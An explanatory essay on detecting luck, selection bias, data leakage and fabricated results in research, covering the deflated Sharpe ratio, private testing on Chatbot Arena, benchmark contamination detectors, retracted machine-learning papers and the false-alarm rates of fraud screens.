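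Trying 100 strategies is easy. Bailey and colleagues describe a popular rule of holding a share whenever its average price over the past m days is higher than its average over the past n days. There are 19,900 ways to choose two different periods of up to 200 days. The researchers calculated that with five years of data, someone who tries more than 45 independent versions can expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of 1 from luck alone. Keeping the best version's expected ratio at 1 takes a little over six years of data for 100 versions and between ten and eleven years for 1,000.

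Testing the best strategy on data held back from the search helps, but only if the researcher doesn't keep reusing that data. Once the researcher has tested 100 strategies on it, the held-back data has become part of the search.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this argument into a test. It has four steps:

1. Estimate N, the number of independent trials, and V, the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
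2. Multiply √V by the expected best of N from the approximation above. The result, SR₀, is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach.
3. Subtract SR₀ from the chosen strategy's Sharpe ratio, SR, and divide by the standard error of SR.
4. Convert the answer into a probability with the normal distribution function Φ.

In full, for T returns,

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

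Both Sharpe ratios are per period (per day, for daily returns), not annual. Skewness is negative when large losses outweigh large gains, and kurtosis is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis each increase the standard error. This penalizes option strategies that can inflate a Sharpe ratio, provided the record includes some of their large losses.

Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over five years of daily data, and their results vary no more than luck would produce. The threshold SR₀ is then 1.13 in annual terms. The best result is 0.47 higher, or 1.05 standard errors, so the DSR is about 85%. If the strategy had been the only one tested and chosen in advance, the threshold would have been zero and the probability above 99.9%.

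A pass mark of 95% is stricter than it sounds. In this example it requires a Sharpe ratio of almost 1.9, but a bar of 1.47 would be enough to limit lucky passes to one search in 20 when the best of 100 strategies is chosen. The test sets the higher bar because it compares the winner with SR₀ as if the winner's score varied as much as any single strategy's, when the best of 100 varies less from one search to the next. An investor who requires 95% will therefore reject some genuine strategies.

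The DSR is also not the probability that the strategy works, because that probability depends on the base rate too. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists this confusion among five common errors, along with failing to adjust for multiple testing.

### How many trials were really different?

N is the hardest input to get right. A hundred copies of one strategy with slightly different settings will rise and fall together, so they count as far fewer than 100 independent trials. Researchers usually group strategies with similar returns and use the number of groups as N.

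*Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) gives an example with 2,304 trials, which grouping reduced to nine independent ones. The chosen strategy had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 over 179 months, below the threshold of 0.11, and its DSR was 0.40. Luck across just nine trials was therefore enough to explain the result. If all 2,304 trials had been independent, with the same variance, the threshold would have been about 0.25 and the DSR about 0.02. A strategy with a slightly better record could pass or fail depending on the grouping, so a researcher who wants it to pass has a reason to prefer fewer groups.

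The variance V can mislead too. If some strategies are truly good and others bad, their Sharpe ratios will be more spread out than luck alone would make them. That raises the threshold and penalises the good ones.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can also show only their best result. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

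*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model and published only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

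The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the gain from testing 20 variants at about 50 points, although the paper's summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants. LMArena's operators objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original plot showed only the largest of several random draws, with a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. If the gain is the expected maximum of such draws, 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among their scores, and 100 points from ten implies about 65.

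Luck in the voting produces a much smaller spread. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error of a score is about 347/√(number of votes), which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 for 3,000. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have landed about two standard errors above its true level, which is 22 points with 1,000 votes each or 13 with 3,000. LMArena got a similar figure, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes.

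The rest of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that these differences are not a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the developer then releases the winning model.

Even a small bias can change the rankings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. As LMArena pointed out, the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that noise. With two copies and a standard error of 11 points, this choice raises the expected published score by about six points.

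LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote. It disappears immediately if the site discards the old votes, but only gradually if the site keeps them. For example, if a lucky variant has 3,000 votes and the site adds 2,000 new ones, 60% of the bias remains.

New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from tailoring a model to voters' tastes. The leaderboard's operators, quoted by Willison (2025), described Meta's Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly released version separately. The main problem here was that the original score belonged to a different model from the one Meta released.

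The leaderboard, now called Arena, still lets developers test several variants privately. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked the score of a model tested this way as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. This reduces the effect of luck, but readers still don't learn how many variants a developer tried.

### Best of several runs, prompts or seeds

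A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the same choice arises on ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which a model always solves 50, solves 40 half of the time and never solves the other ten. One could honestly calculate three different scores for it:

| What the developer reports | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average over many runs | 70% |
| Best of ten complete runs | about 75% |
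| Questions solved at least once in ten attempts | about 90% |

The last score is called pass@10. It is useful when something can check the answers, as when a programmer runs the tests on ten proposed fixes and keeps one that works. It is misleading when compared with another model's score from a single attempt. Reporting the best of ten full runs is harder to defend, because users can't choose a lucky run of the whole test. Anthropic's 93.9% for Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified was an average over five runs, which avoids this problem.

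Choosing among random seeds can also make luck look like an improvement. A seed fixes the random choices a program makes during training, such as a network's starting values. A researcher who trains a new method with ten seeds, reports the best result and compares it with one run of the old method will usually find an improvement even if the methods are equally good.

Prompts and test set-ups differ because some really are better than others. A developer can choose the best prompt on one set of questions and then report its score on another, which removes the luck but keeps the real gain. Comparisons can still be unfair if rival systems didn't get the same treatment. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter blames changes that OpenAI made to the set-up, which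 he thinks were perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

### Too many successes in a set of studies

Reported successes can sometimes reveal that failed attempts are missing. In 2007 the medical researchers John Ioannidis and Thomas Trikalinos proposed a test for an excess of significant findings. For each study in a set, an investigator estimates its statistical power, the chance that it would find a significant result if the effect were real and of a plausible size. The investigator then adds up these chances to get the expected number of significant results and compares it with the number reported.

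If ten studies each have a power of 50%, about five should succeed, and the chance that nine or more do is 1.1%. Nine successes would therefore suggest that someone left out failures or adjusted the analyses until they worked.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated power. If the power was really 80%, nine or more successes would happen 38% of the time. Investigators often estimate the effect from the published studies, and if the failures are missing, that estimate is too large. The estimated power is then too high, so the test misses some of the selection. Studies may also measure effects of different sizes, and power calculated from a single average effect can be wrong for each of them.

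The psychologist Gregory Francis applied the test to individual psychology papers, and Uri Simonsohn, who studies research methods, objected that such critiques can be cherry-picked too. An investigator who tests 100 honest papers at a 5% threshold will flag about five, and these look damning if the investigator doesn't report the other 95. Even a correct flag shows only that results are probably missing, and the effect may still be real.

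The same reasoning applies to a machine-learning paper whose new method wins on every benchmark. If the method's true lead on each benchmark is one standard error, it should win each one about 84% of the time, so its chance of winning all 20 of 20 independent benchmarks is only 3%. But benchmarks often test similar skills, and a method that is lucky on one may well be lucky on the next, so the real chance is higher.

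### What to disclose

The correction is simple once the failed attempts are known. *Machine Learning*, a paper from the investment firm AQR, calls disclosure of the discarded intermediate results the key to the problem. For a trading strategy, the developer would disclose the returns of every version tried, so that a reader can estimate both N and V. For a benchmark score, the developer would disclose the number of runs, prompts and set-ups, the score of each, and how they chose among them.

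Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every private result and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena instead shares those results privately with the developer. Arena knows how many variants each developer has tested, so it could publish that number without revealing anything about the models.

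If nobody discloses the number of attempts, a reader can still calculate how many it would take to explain the result by luck. With five years of data, an even chance of finding a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck requires testing about 54 independent worthless strategies, which can be done in an afternoon. A ratio of 2 requires about 180,000. A computer can run that many backtests, but making them independent would be hard. *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests, takes a more cautious approach when the history of attempts is incomplete, reporting results only as conditional on the strategies in the study.

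Some researchers now keep a complete record of their trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) lists 545 trials up to the evaluation of its pre-registered strategies, which the researchers had fixed in advance. Because the test covered only 139 days, the threshold for one of these strategies was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 a year, and none came close. The 545 trials include other kinds, such as measures of forecast accuracy, so the count may overstate how many chances luck had to produce a good Sharpe ratio.

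An AI agent can run dozens of backtests before its user sees any results, but software can count them. In *What survives honest evaluation*, Gencay (2026) built a system in which a language model can test a strategy only through a tool that records every attempt. The system also repeatedly splits the data in half, picks the best strategy on one half and checks whether it falls below the median on the other. If the search finds only luck, the chosen strategy should fall below the median about half the time.

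Gencay's checks rejected every trading strategy that two language models found in searches of up to 100 candidates, but accepted simple benchmark portfolios. Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed all the statistical tests, because a correction for luck can't detect leakage.

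## Tracing leaked data and invented numbers in machine-learning papers

Gencay's planted trading strategy passed every test for luck because its fault was in the data. To find a fault like that, an auditor has to work out how the test answers could have reached the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types of leakage. Each one suggests a check:

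| Type of leakage | Example | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No separate test set | Researchers score a model on its own training data | Score it on new cases |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values before splitting the data | Split first, then prepare each part |
| Joint choice of inputs | They pick the inputs that best predict the outcome in the whole dataset | Choose again from the training part alone |
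| Duplicates | The same case is in both parts | Search for matching rows |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs | Ask what a real user would know in advance |
| Data from the future | A model trains on later years than it is tested on | Split by date |
| Related cases | Images from one patient are in both parts | Keep each patient in one part |
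| Unrepresentative test set | An autism study leaves out borderline cases | Compare the test cases with the people the claim is about |

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 fields in which researchers had found data leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

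Some reviewers listed only the papers with errors, so these totals don't give a base rate. But 20 of the 41 reviews on the website also give the number of papers examined. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. The rate ranged from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in a review of satellite imaging. People probably tend to review fields they already distrust, so 55% may be too high for science as a whole. However, most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, so they will have missed some errors.

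### The civil-war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also audited one field themselves, the prediction of civil wars. They found 12 suitable papers with complete code and data. Four claimed that complex models, such as random forests, were better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method, and the pair found leakage only in those four. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an early draft of the study, the text of the papers did not reveal the errors, which the pair found by reading the code.

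One team filled in missing values by imputation, which estimates them from the rest of the data. The team imputed the training and test data together, with the outcomes included, so the test set took on the patterns of the training set. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing; if only a few had been, the error might have mattered little. Two other teams reused the first team's imputed data, so three papers that seemed to confirm one another shared an error. One of the two later papers had been written to point out other mistakes in the first team's work.

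The fourth team gave its model every column of a dataset except the outcome. Some of those columns contained other researchers' records of civil wars. Without these columns, no model did better than assuming that each country would repeat its previous year's outcome.

The corrections removed the complex models' advantage in three of the papers. In the one that had criticised the first team, the advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.015, or to 0.01 in the published version of the audit. The other eight papers may also contain errors, because Kapoor and Narayanan generally didn't rerun code that looked sound. They found that one of these papers had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% range of 0.66 to 0.95, which is too wide to show that its model was better than the alternatives.

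### Duplicates and old answers

Hunter Moseley's laboratory compared methods for predicting which metabolic pathways a molecule belongs to, and newer methods seemed steadily better. *In the AI science boom, beware* (Moseley, 2024) reports that more than 1,700 of the 6,648 entries in a standard dataset appeared more than once. Without the duplicates, the F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The laboratory found the problem because two of the three teams that had used the dataset had shared their data and code. The third apparently had not, so nobody could properly check its result.

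Training and test data can overlap even when researchers report that they were separate. The developers of a genetic test for autism reported an AUC of 0.955 and wrote that nobody appeared in both sets. But their code numbered people differently in the two sets, and when other researchers simulated it, about 80% of the test cases had also been used in training. Fixing this lowered the AUC to 0.61. The journal withdrew the paper because of analytical errors (JMIR Editorial Office, *Retraction*, 2025).

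Sometimes only a subject expert notices an error. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a model trained on a database of 22 million enzymes. The model did well on a held-out test, and its developers then used it to predict the functions of about 450 poorly understood enzymes. They tested three in the laboratory and reported that all three predictions were right. The microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied one of the three more than a decade earlier and knew that the prediction was wrong.

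She and her colleagues then went through the rest. They found that 135 of the supposedly new results were already in the database that had supplied the training data. Another 148 repeated the same very specific functions implausibly often, up to 12 times. The model had also predicted that one enzyme in the bacterium *E. coli* makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* doesn't produce.

### Cancer type from microbial DNA

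In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in Nature that a model could identify a cancer from microbial DNA because different cancers contain different microbes. They analysed 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate.

Doctors can usually tell what kind of cancer a sample contains, so high accuracy is possible on this task. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, thought the models' accuracy surprisingly high, but they were worried by the microbes the models relied on. Some had never been found in humans, only in the ocean, plants or extreme environments.

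Gihawi and colleagues traced this to two errors. The first was in how Poore and colleagues identified microbes. Poore and colleagues discarded DNA fragments that matched the human genome, then compared the rest with a collection of microbial genomes. This filtering is imperfect, and in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked, it left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human fragments in each sample. Many draft bacterial genomes in public databases mistakenly include stretches of human DNA. Because the collection didn't include the human genome, the leftover human fragments matched these stretches and were counted as bacteria.

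When Gihawi and colleagues reanalysed 156 bladder samples with a cleaner collection of genomes, the average number of *Streptococcus* fragments fell from 560,000 to 36. To confirm the cause of the mistake, they reproduced it by comparing the fragments from one tumour with *Streptococcus* genomes alone. They got more than 1.4 million matches, and 98.1% of the matching fragments were human.

The second error explains the near-perfect accuracy, which wrong counts alone don't. Poore and colleagues had adjusted the counts to remove differences between laboratories, and the adjustment gave some cancers distinctive values. For example, all 79 samples of one adrenal cancer had a raw count of zero for the virus *Hepandensovirus*. After the adjustment, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore pick out 90% of these cancers using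 a virus that nobody had detected in any of them. An auditor can find this kind of leak by comparing the values of a model's most heavily weighted inputs before and after processing.

The original researchers defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), citing support from an independent group of patients. Austin and Korem argued that a legitimate adjustment can also make zeros informative. For instance, if the adjustment adds a small constant to every count and then divides by the sample's total, a zero gets a lower value in a sample with more microbes. Salzberg replied in *Reply to Austin and Korem* (2025) that his team had never made the claim they were refuting. In any case, Austin and Korem's argument doesn't justify using counts that consist mostly of human DNA.

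Nature retracted the paper in 2024. It had more than 600 citations by the time the errors came to light, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, a recount of 5,734 samples, lists at least a dozen other studies that reused the faulty data. A journal retracted one follow-up paper in 2025, according to the review *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* (2026).

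Some links between microbes and tumours are real, though. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) rejects many published links as unreliable but reports laboratory evidence that the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* makes oral cancer cells grow faster.

### Autism from photographs of the eye

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained a model on retinal photographs of 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 who were not autistic. The model separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The idea was reasonable, since the work on predicting sex showed that such photographs can contain information doctors don't see, but the perfect score was suspicious.

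Doctors diagnose autism from behaviour, and they miss some cases. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that one American child in 36 is autistic, which would be about 13 in a group of 479. If a fifth of autistic children are undiagnosed, the comparison group would probably include two or three of them. A model that really recognised autism should have flagged these children, as *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2024) points out, but Kim and colleagues' model agreed with every label.

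The same article quotes the researchers' explanation that they photographed the autistic participants in a specially prepared, welcoming room. The other photographs came from a general eye-examination room and from hospital records going back to 2007, while the researchers recruited the autistic participants in 2022. Any consistent difference in cameras, lighting or file processing could have separated the groups. Kim and colleagues had noticed one such difference, the panels of text at the top and bottom of most comparison photographs, and cropped those strips from all the images.

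The severity results help test this explanation because all of those photographs showed autistic participants. The model's AUC was 0.74 when trained examiners rated severity, and 0.44, no better than guessing, when the ratings came from a questionnaire. We would expect a perfect score between the two groups and poor scores within one of them if the model was recognising how the photographs were taken. But severity may also be harder to see in a retina, and the researchers had fewer photographs for that task.

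Kim and colleagues found that the AUC stayed at 1.00 when the model was given only the 10% of each image around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They took this as a sign that the disc differs in autism. However, a tenth of a photograph also shows its colour and sharpness. Blacking out the disc and checking whether the score falls would be more informative. Researchers could also train the model to distinguish early from recent photographs of children who aren't autistic. If it can do that perfectly too, the age of the photographs may well explain the original score. The most convincing test would be to photograph new children from both groups in the same room with the same camera.

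### Contamination detectors and their false alarms

Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, so auditors have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. One approach is membership inference, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a text than to similar text that was not in its training data. Many of these tests use perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Low perplexity suggests that the text may have been in the training data.

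It is hard to find similar text that the model wasn't trained on. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes an experiment by Duan and colleagues on models whose training data are public. Membership inference did barely better than guessing at distinguishing documents in the training set from others that the dataset's creators had held back. Many tests that report higher scores compare older texts from the training data with newer texts that weren't in it. Das and colleagues got high AUCs on such comparisons without using the model, by training a classifier to detect differences in topic and style between the old and new texts.

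He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, compared five detectors on mathematics problems. These are the results for the model Qwen-2.5-7B:

| What the detector looks for | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Detection rate after rewording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model completes the problem word for word | 100% | 11.6% | 16.7% |
| Model fills in missing parts | 92.7% | 14.5% | 21.3% |
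| Low perplexity | 87.6% | 1.1% | 29.2% |
| Repeated answers are very similar | 64.7% | 28.0% | 62.6% |
| Model settles on an answer early in its layers (LogitTrace) | 95.6% | 5.6% | 63.1% |

The 100% in the first row means little because He and colleagues, who didn't know which problems were in the training data, labelled a problem as contaminated if the model could complete it word for word. The clean problems were newer than the models, so this was also a comparison by date, and differences between old and new problems may explain some of the detectors' apparent success.

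A false alarm rate measured on one model also may not hold for another. Perplexity's was 1.1% here but 39.7% on Qwen-3-8B, where its detection rate was 70%. If 5% of a benchmark's problems were contaminated, only about 8% of perplexity's flags on Qwen-3-8B would be right, compared with 47% of flags at LogitTrace's rates in the table.

In a fairer test, He and colleagues also trained a model on certain problems and applied LogitTrace to those problems before and after training. The share it flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1%. The trained model could complete 78.5% of the problems word for word, so LogitTrace was missing many that the model had memorised.

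Braun tried to build a contamination detector that subtracts the ordinary differences between two sets of text. In simulations without any contamination, the false alarm rate of one early version ranged from 3% to 99%, depending on the size of the comparison set. The corrected version worked in simulations but detected no contamination in real models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. One result had looked significant (p = 0.0075), but its p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction.

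Tests of a whole benchmark can detect leaked data better than tests of single questions, because many weak signals add up. Oren and colleagues designed one that needs no comparison text. If the questions in a benchmark file are in an arbitrary order, a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to rate that order the most probable than any other. When an auditor compares the published order with 999 random shuffles, such a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published order the highest probability. The false alarm rate is therefore known, but the test misses models trained on the questions separately or in different words.

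Researchers can also write a new benchmark of matching difficulty and compare scores. The company Scale AI did this with GSM1k, a counterpart to the school mathematics test GSM8K. If a model scores around 80% on two tests of 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points, so a drop of two or three points could be luck. A larger drop might come from contamination or from new questions that are harder than intended.

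Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, looked for models that do better when questions are damaged. They had several copies of a model delete and rewrite parts of each question, then gave the combined versions to another copy to answer. Many of the models sometimes scored higher this way than with the full question, which the researchers attributed to fragments triggering memories of the benchmark. But the test used only 100 questions. If the damage switched 20 answers between right and wrong at random, the difference in scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The researchers also tried different numbers of copies, so each model had several chances to score higher by luck.

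### Accuracy figures that can't be right

Arithmetic can sometimes show that a reported result is impossible, which helps when the result was made up and there may be no data to examine. Suppose a paper claims 95% accuracy on 30 test cases. Getting 28 right is 93.3% and getting 29 right is 96.7%, so no number of correct answers gives 95%. After rounding, only 31 of the 101 whole percentages from 0% to 100% are possible with 30 cases, so someone who picked one at random would be caught about 69% of the time. With 100 cases or more, every whole percentage is possible, so the check only works if the paper reports decimals.

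Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced this idea in 2017 as the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". They applied it to averages of whole-number answers in psychology papers, and about half of the 71 papers they could test had at least one impossible average. Most of these errors are probably innocent. A researcher may have mistyped a number or left out some participants without saying so. In machine learning, a paper may report an average over several test sets of different sizes, which can produce values that a single test set can't.

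György Kovács and Attila Fazekas extended the idea to papers that report several scores. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a model identifies, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly rules out. With P positive and N negative cases,

accuracy = (P × sensitivity + N × specificity) / (P + N)

Accuracy therefore has to lie between the other two. More generally, an auditor can check whether any possible combination of correct positives and negatives would give all three published scores after rounding. If none does, either a score is wrong or the researchers didn't test the model on the cases they described.

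Kovács and Fazekas first used this method on more than 100 papers about tracing blood vessels in retinal photographs. Most researchers in the field use the same 20 test images, from a collection called DRIVE, so their scores should be comparable. Each image shows a bright disc on a black background, and the background fills about 30% of the frame. Programs easily classify the background correctly, so including it raises an accuracy of 95.5% within the disc to almost 97%. Counting with and without the background gives different numbers of negative pixels, so the published scores usually fit only one way of counting. Kovács and Fazekas found that most rankings had mixed the two. Some papers had reported near-perfect accuracy, but after correction the highest was 95.82%, about one point above human annotators.

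They also tested studies that predict premature birth from electrical activity in the womb. These studies used a public set of 300 recordings, only 38 of them from premature births. Many researchers made up for the shortage by generating synthetic premature cases. Generating them before splitting the data is the mistake that produced the hit-song result. Vandewiele and colleagues had found leakage in 21 of 24 such papers, according to *REFORMS*, a set of reporting guidelines.

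Readers can detect this mistake from the scores alone. Suppose a paper reports a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. With 38 premature and 262 full-term births, accuracy must be 86% or 87%. If synthetic cases have made the two groups equal in size, it will be about 90%. A reported accuracy of 90% would therefore show that the test set contained synthetic cases, even if the paper didn't mention them. However, none of these checks will catch someone who invents the counts and then calculates the scores from them.

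### The largest effect a method can produce

A number can also be arithmetically possible but too large to believe. In 2021, the psychologist Joe Hilgard proposed a test for this, which he called a maximal positive control. The investigator uses the same measure as the suspicious study in an experiment where the effect is bound to be obvious, to estimate the largest effect the measure can show.

Suppose a study claims that a violent video game makes people write story endings that are three standard deviations more violent. An investigator could ask one group to write violent endings and another to write peaceful ones. If even these instructions produce a difference of only two standard deviations, it is hard to see how a game could produce three. Hilgard ran such controls for three measures of aggressive thinking and found published effects at least as large as those his instructions produced.

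This method measures the ceiling directly, so researchers don't have to calculate it from the reliability of a measurement. It takes much less effort than repeating the original study, which might have required weeks of gaming. But the ceiling is uncertain if the control has few participants, and it may be too low for a population whose members are more alike, because their smaller standard deviation makes the same difference count as a larger effect.

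### The MIT paper on AI and materials

In November 2024 an MIT doctoral student in economics posted a paper on how AI had changed research at a large American company. It reported that, in a randomised trial of 1,018 scientists, those with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent MIT economists, praised the paper in the press.

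In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor wrote that they had developed concerns over time and taken them to the university, which began a confidential review in early February. MIT cited privacy laws for not disclosing the review's outcome, so it didn't say in its statement whether the student invented the data. The preprint server arXiv removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note in The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

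The first doubts reportedly came from outside economics. According to ITC.ua, a programmer with a degree in materials science asked MIT professors how the AI tool worked and how anyone had established that it increased innovation. Neither question depends on a performance ceiling. The claimed 44% increase was plausible, and a writer at The BS Detector who also has a background in materials science admits in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* to finding the headlines unsurprising and not reading the paper at the time.

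That article, written after MIT's statement, lists problems that a closer reading would have revealed. Very few American companies employ more than 1,000 people to discover materials, and fewer still divide them fairly evenly among fields as different as metals and biomaterials. It was also odd that such a company would run a large trial on its own staff and give the results to a first-year student. Nearly every analysis in the paper had a clear, statistically significant result. The paper also used a single scale to measure how new each material's atomic structure was, although alloys and polymers can't easily be compared that way.

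These signs are easier to see in hindsight, and honest papers have some of them. Companies do share confidential data with economists, and a large trial can produce clear results. Confirming with the company that the trial had taken place would have been the better check. Even that can fail if the confirmation comes through the author. The BS Detector cites a social media post saying that the glass maker Corning had filed a complaint against the student in January 2025 for registering the web address corningresearch.com. The article's author suspects that the student used the address to make the data look genuine, but calls this only a possibility.

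### Reflection 70B

In September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama trained to look for mistakes in its own reasoning. Shumer reported that it scored 99.2% on GSM8K.

Errors in the answer key were one of the first reasons for doubt. Hugh Zhang, who had worked on GSM1k, replied that more than 1% of GSM8K's official answers were probably wrong, so a score above 99% was surprising. A later clean-up of the 1,319 questions supports him. It found ten wrong answers and removed another 110 questions as ambiguous or otherwise faulty. To reach 99.2%, a model that solved every sound question would also have to give the expected answer to nearly all of those 110.

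Other people could test the claim because Shumer had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Within days, Artificial Analysis found that the published model did worse than the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but the testers couldn't tell which model they were using. Some users suspected the server was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer's collaborator, Sahil Chaudhary, denied this.

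In October Chaudhary published an account of what had happened, along with the code and data needed to repeat the tests. He said a bug in the original scoring code had inflated two of the mathematics results, and his corrected score for GSM8K was about 95%.

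## How often a flag is a false alarm

The people who doubted Reflection 70B were right, but doubts that end in a satisfactory explanation get much less attention. To estimate how often flags are right, we need screens whose flags someone has followed up or, failing that, measured error rates to put into Bayes' rule.

Hedge funds supply a complete set of figures. Bollen and Pool's score of suspicious return patterns caught about half of the funds charged with reporting violations, at a threshold that flags 10% of uncharged funds. Vanderbilt University gives the numbers of problem funds and other funds as 195 and 8,575, which makes the base rate 2.2%. The predictive value is then

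(0.5 × 0.022) / (0.5 × 0.022 + 0.1 × 0.978) = 0.011 / 0.109, or about 10%

About one flag in ten is correct. That figure is slightly too high, because the 195 funds include some charged only with trading violations, which the score is worse at detecting.

| Screen | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Base rate | Predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge funds: patterns in returns | 50% | 10% | 2.2% | 10% |
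| Company accounts: Beneish's M-score | 50% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Company accounts: newer models | 70% | 40% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Chess: z-score of 4 or more | 10–100% (assumed) | 0.003% | 0.01% | 24–76% |
| Clinical trials: Carlisle's test | unknown | 0.5% | unknown | 55% |
| Psychology: statcheck, per p-value | 85% | 2.9% | 5% | 60% |
| Machine learning: AI audit of rerun experiments | 79% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 89% |
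| Machine learning: AI search for errors in papers | 60% | unknown | unknown | 83% |
| Language models: completing test questions | unknown | 2–13% | unknown | unknown |

The rows cover different faults, from accounting fraud to a mistyped p-value, so the last column can't be used to rank the methods. The chess figures come from Regan's model and his estimate of how many players cheat, not from a count of confirmed cases.

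The hedge-fund score and the AI audit differ in predictive value mostly because of their false alarm rates. If the score flagged 0.5% of honest funds instead of 10%, its predictive value would rise from 10% to 69%. But the score uses only monthly returns, while the audit can use the full record of each experiment.

### Company accounts

Accounting professor Daniel Beneish developed the M-score in the 1990s to find companies that manipulate their earnings. It combines eight measures from a company's accounts, such as whether unpaid customer bills are growing faster than sales. CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013) reports that in a sample held back for testing, the score missed 50% of the manipulators and flagged 7.2% of the innocent companies.

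The university's Kelley School of Business gives an example with 60 frauds among 10,000 listed companies. The M-score would flag 30 of the frauds and about 716 honest companies. Newer models would catch 42 frauds but flag 3,976 honest companies.

A screen whose flags are usually wrong can still be worth using if each false alarm does little harm. Beneish estimates that a manipulator's shares lose about 40% of their value in the quarter when the manipulation becomes public, while an honest company's shares gain about 2%. An investor who avoids every flagged share therefore breaks even if one flag in 21 (4.8%) is right, which is close to the 4% of M-score flags that are right.

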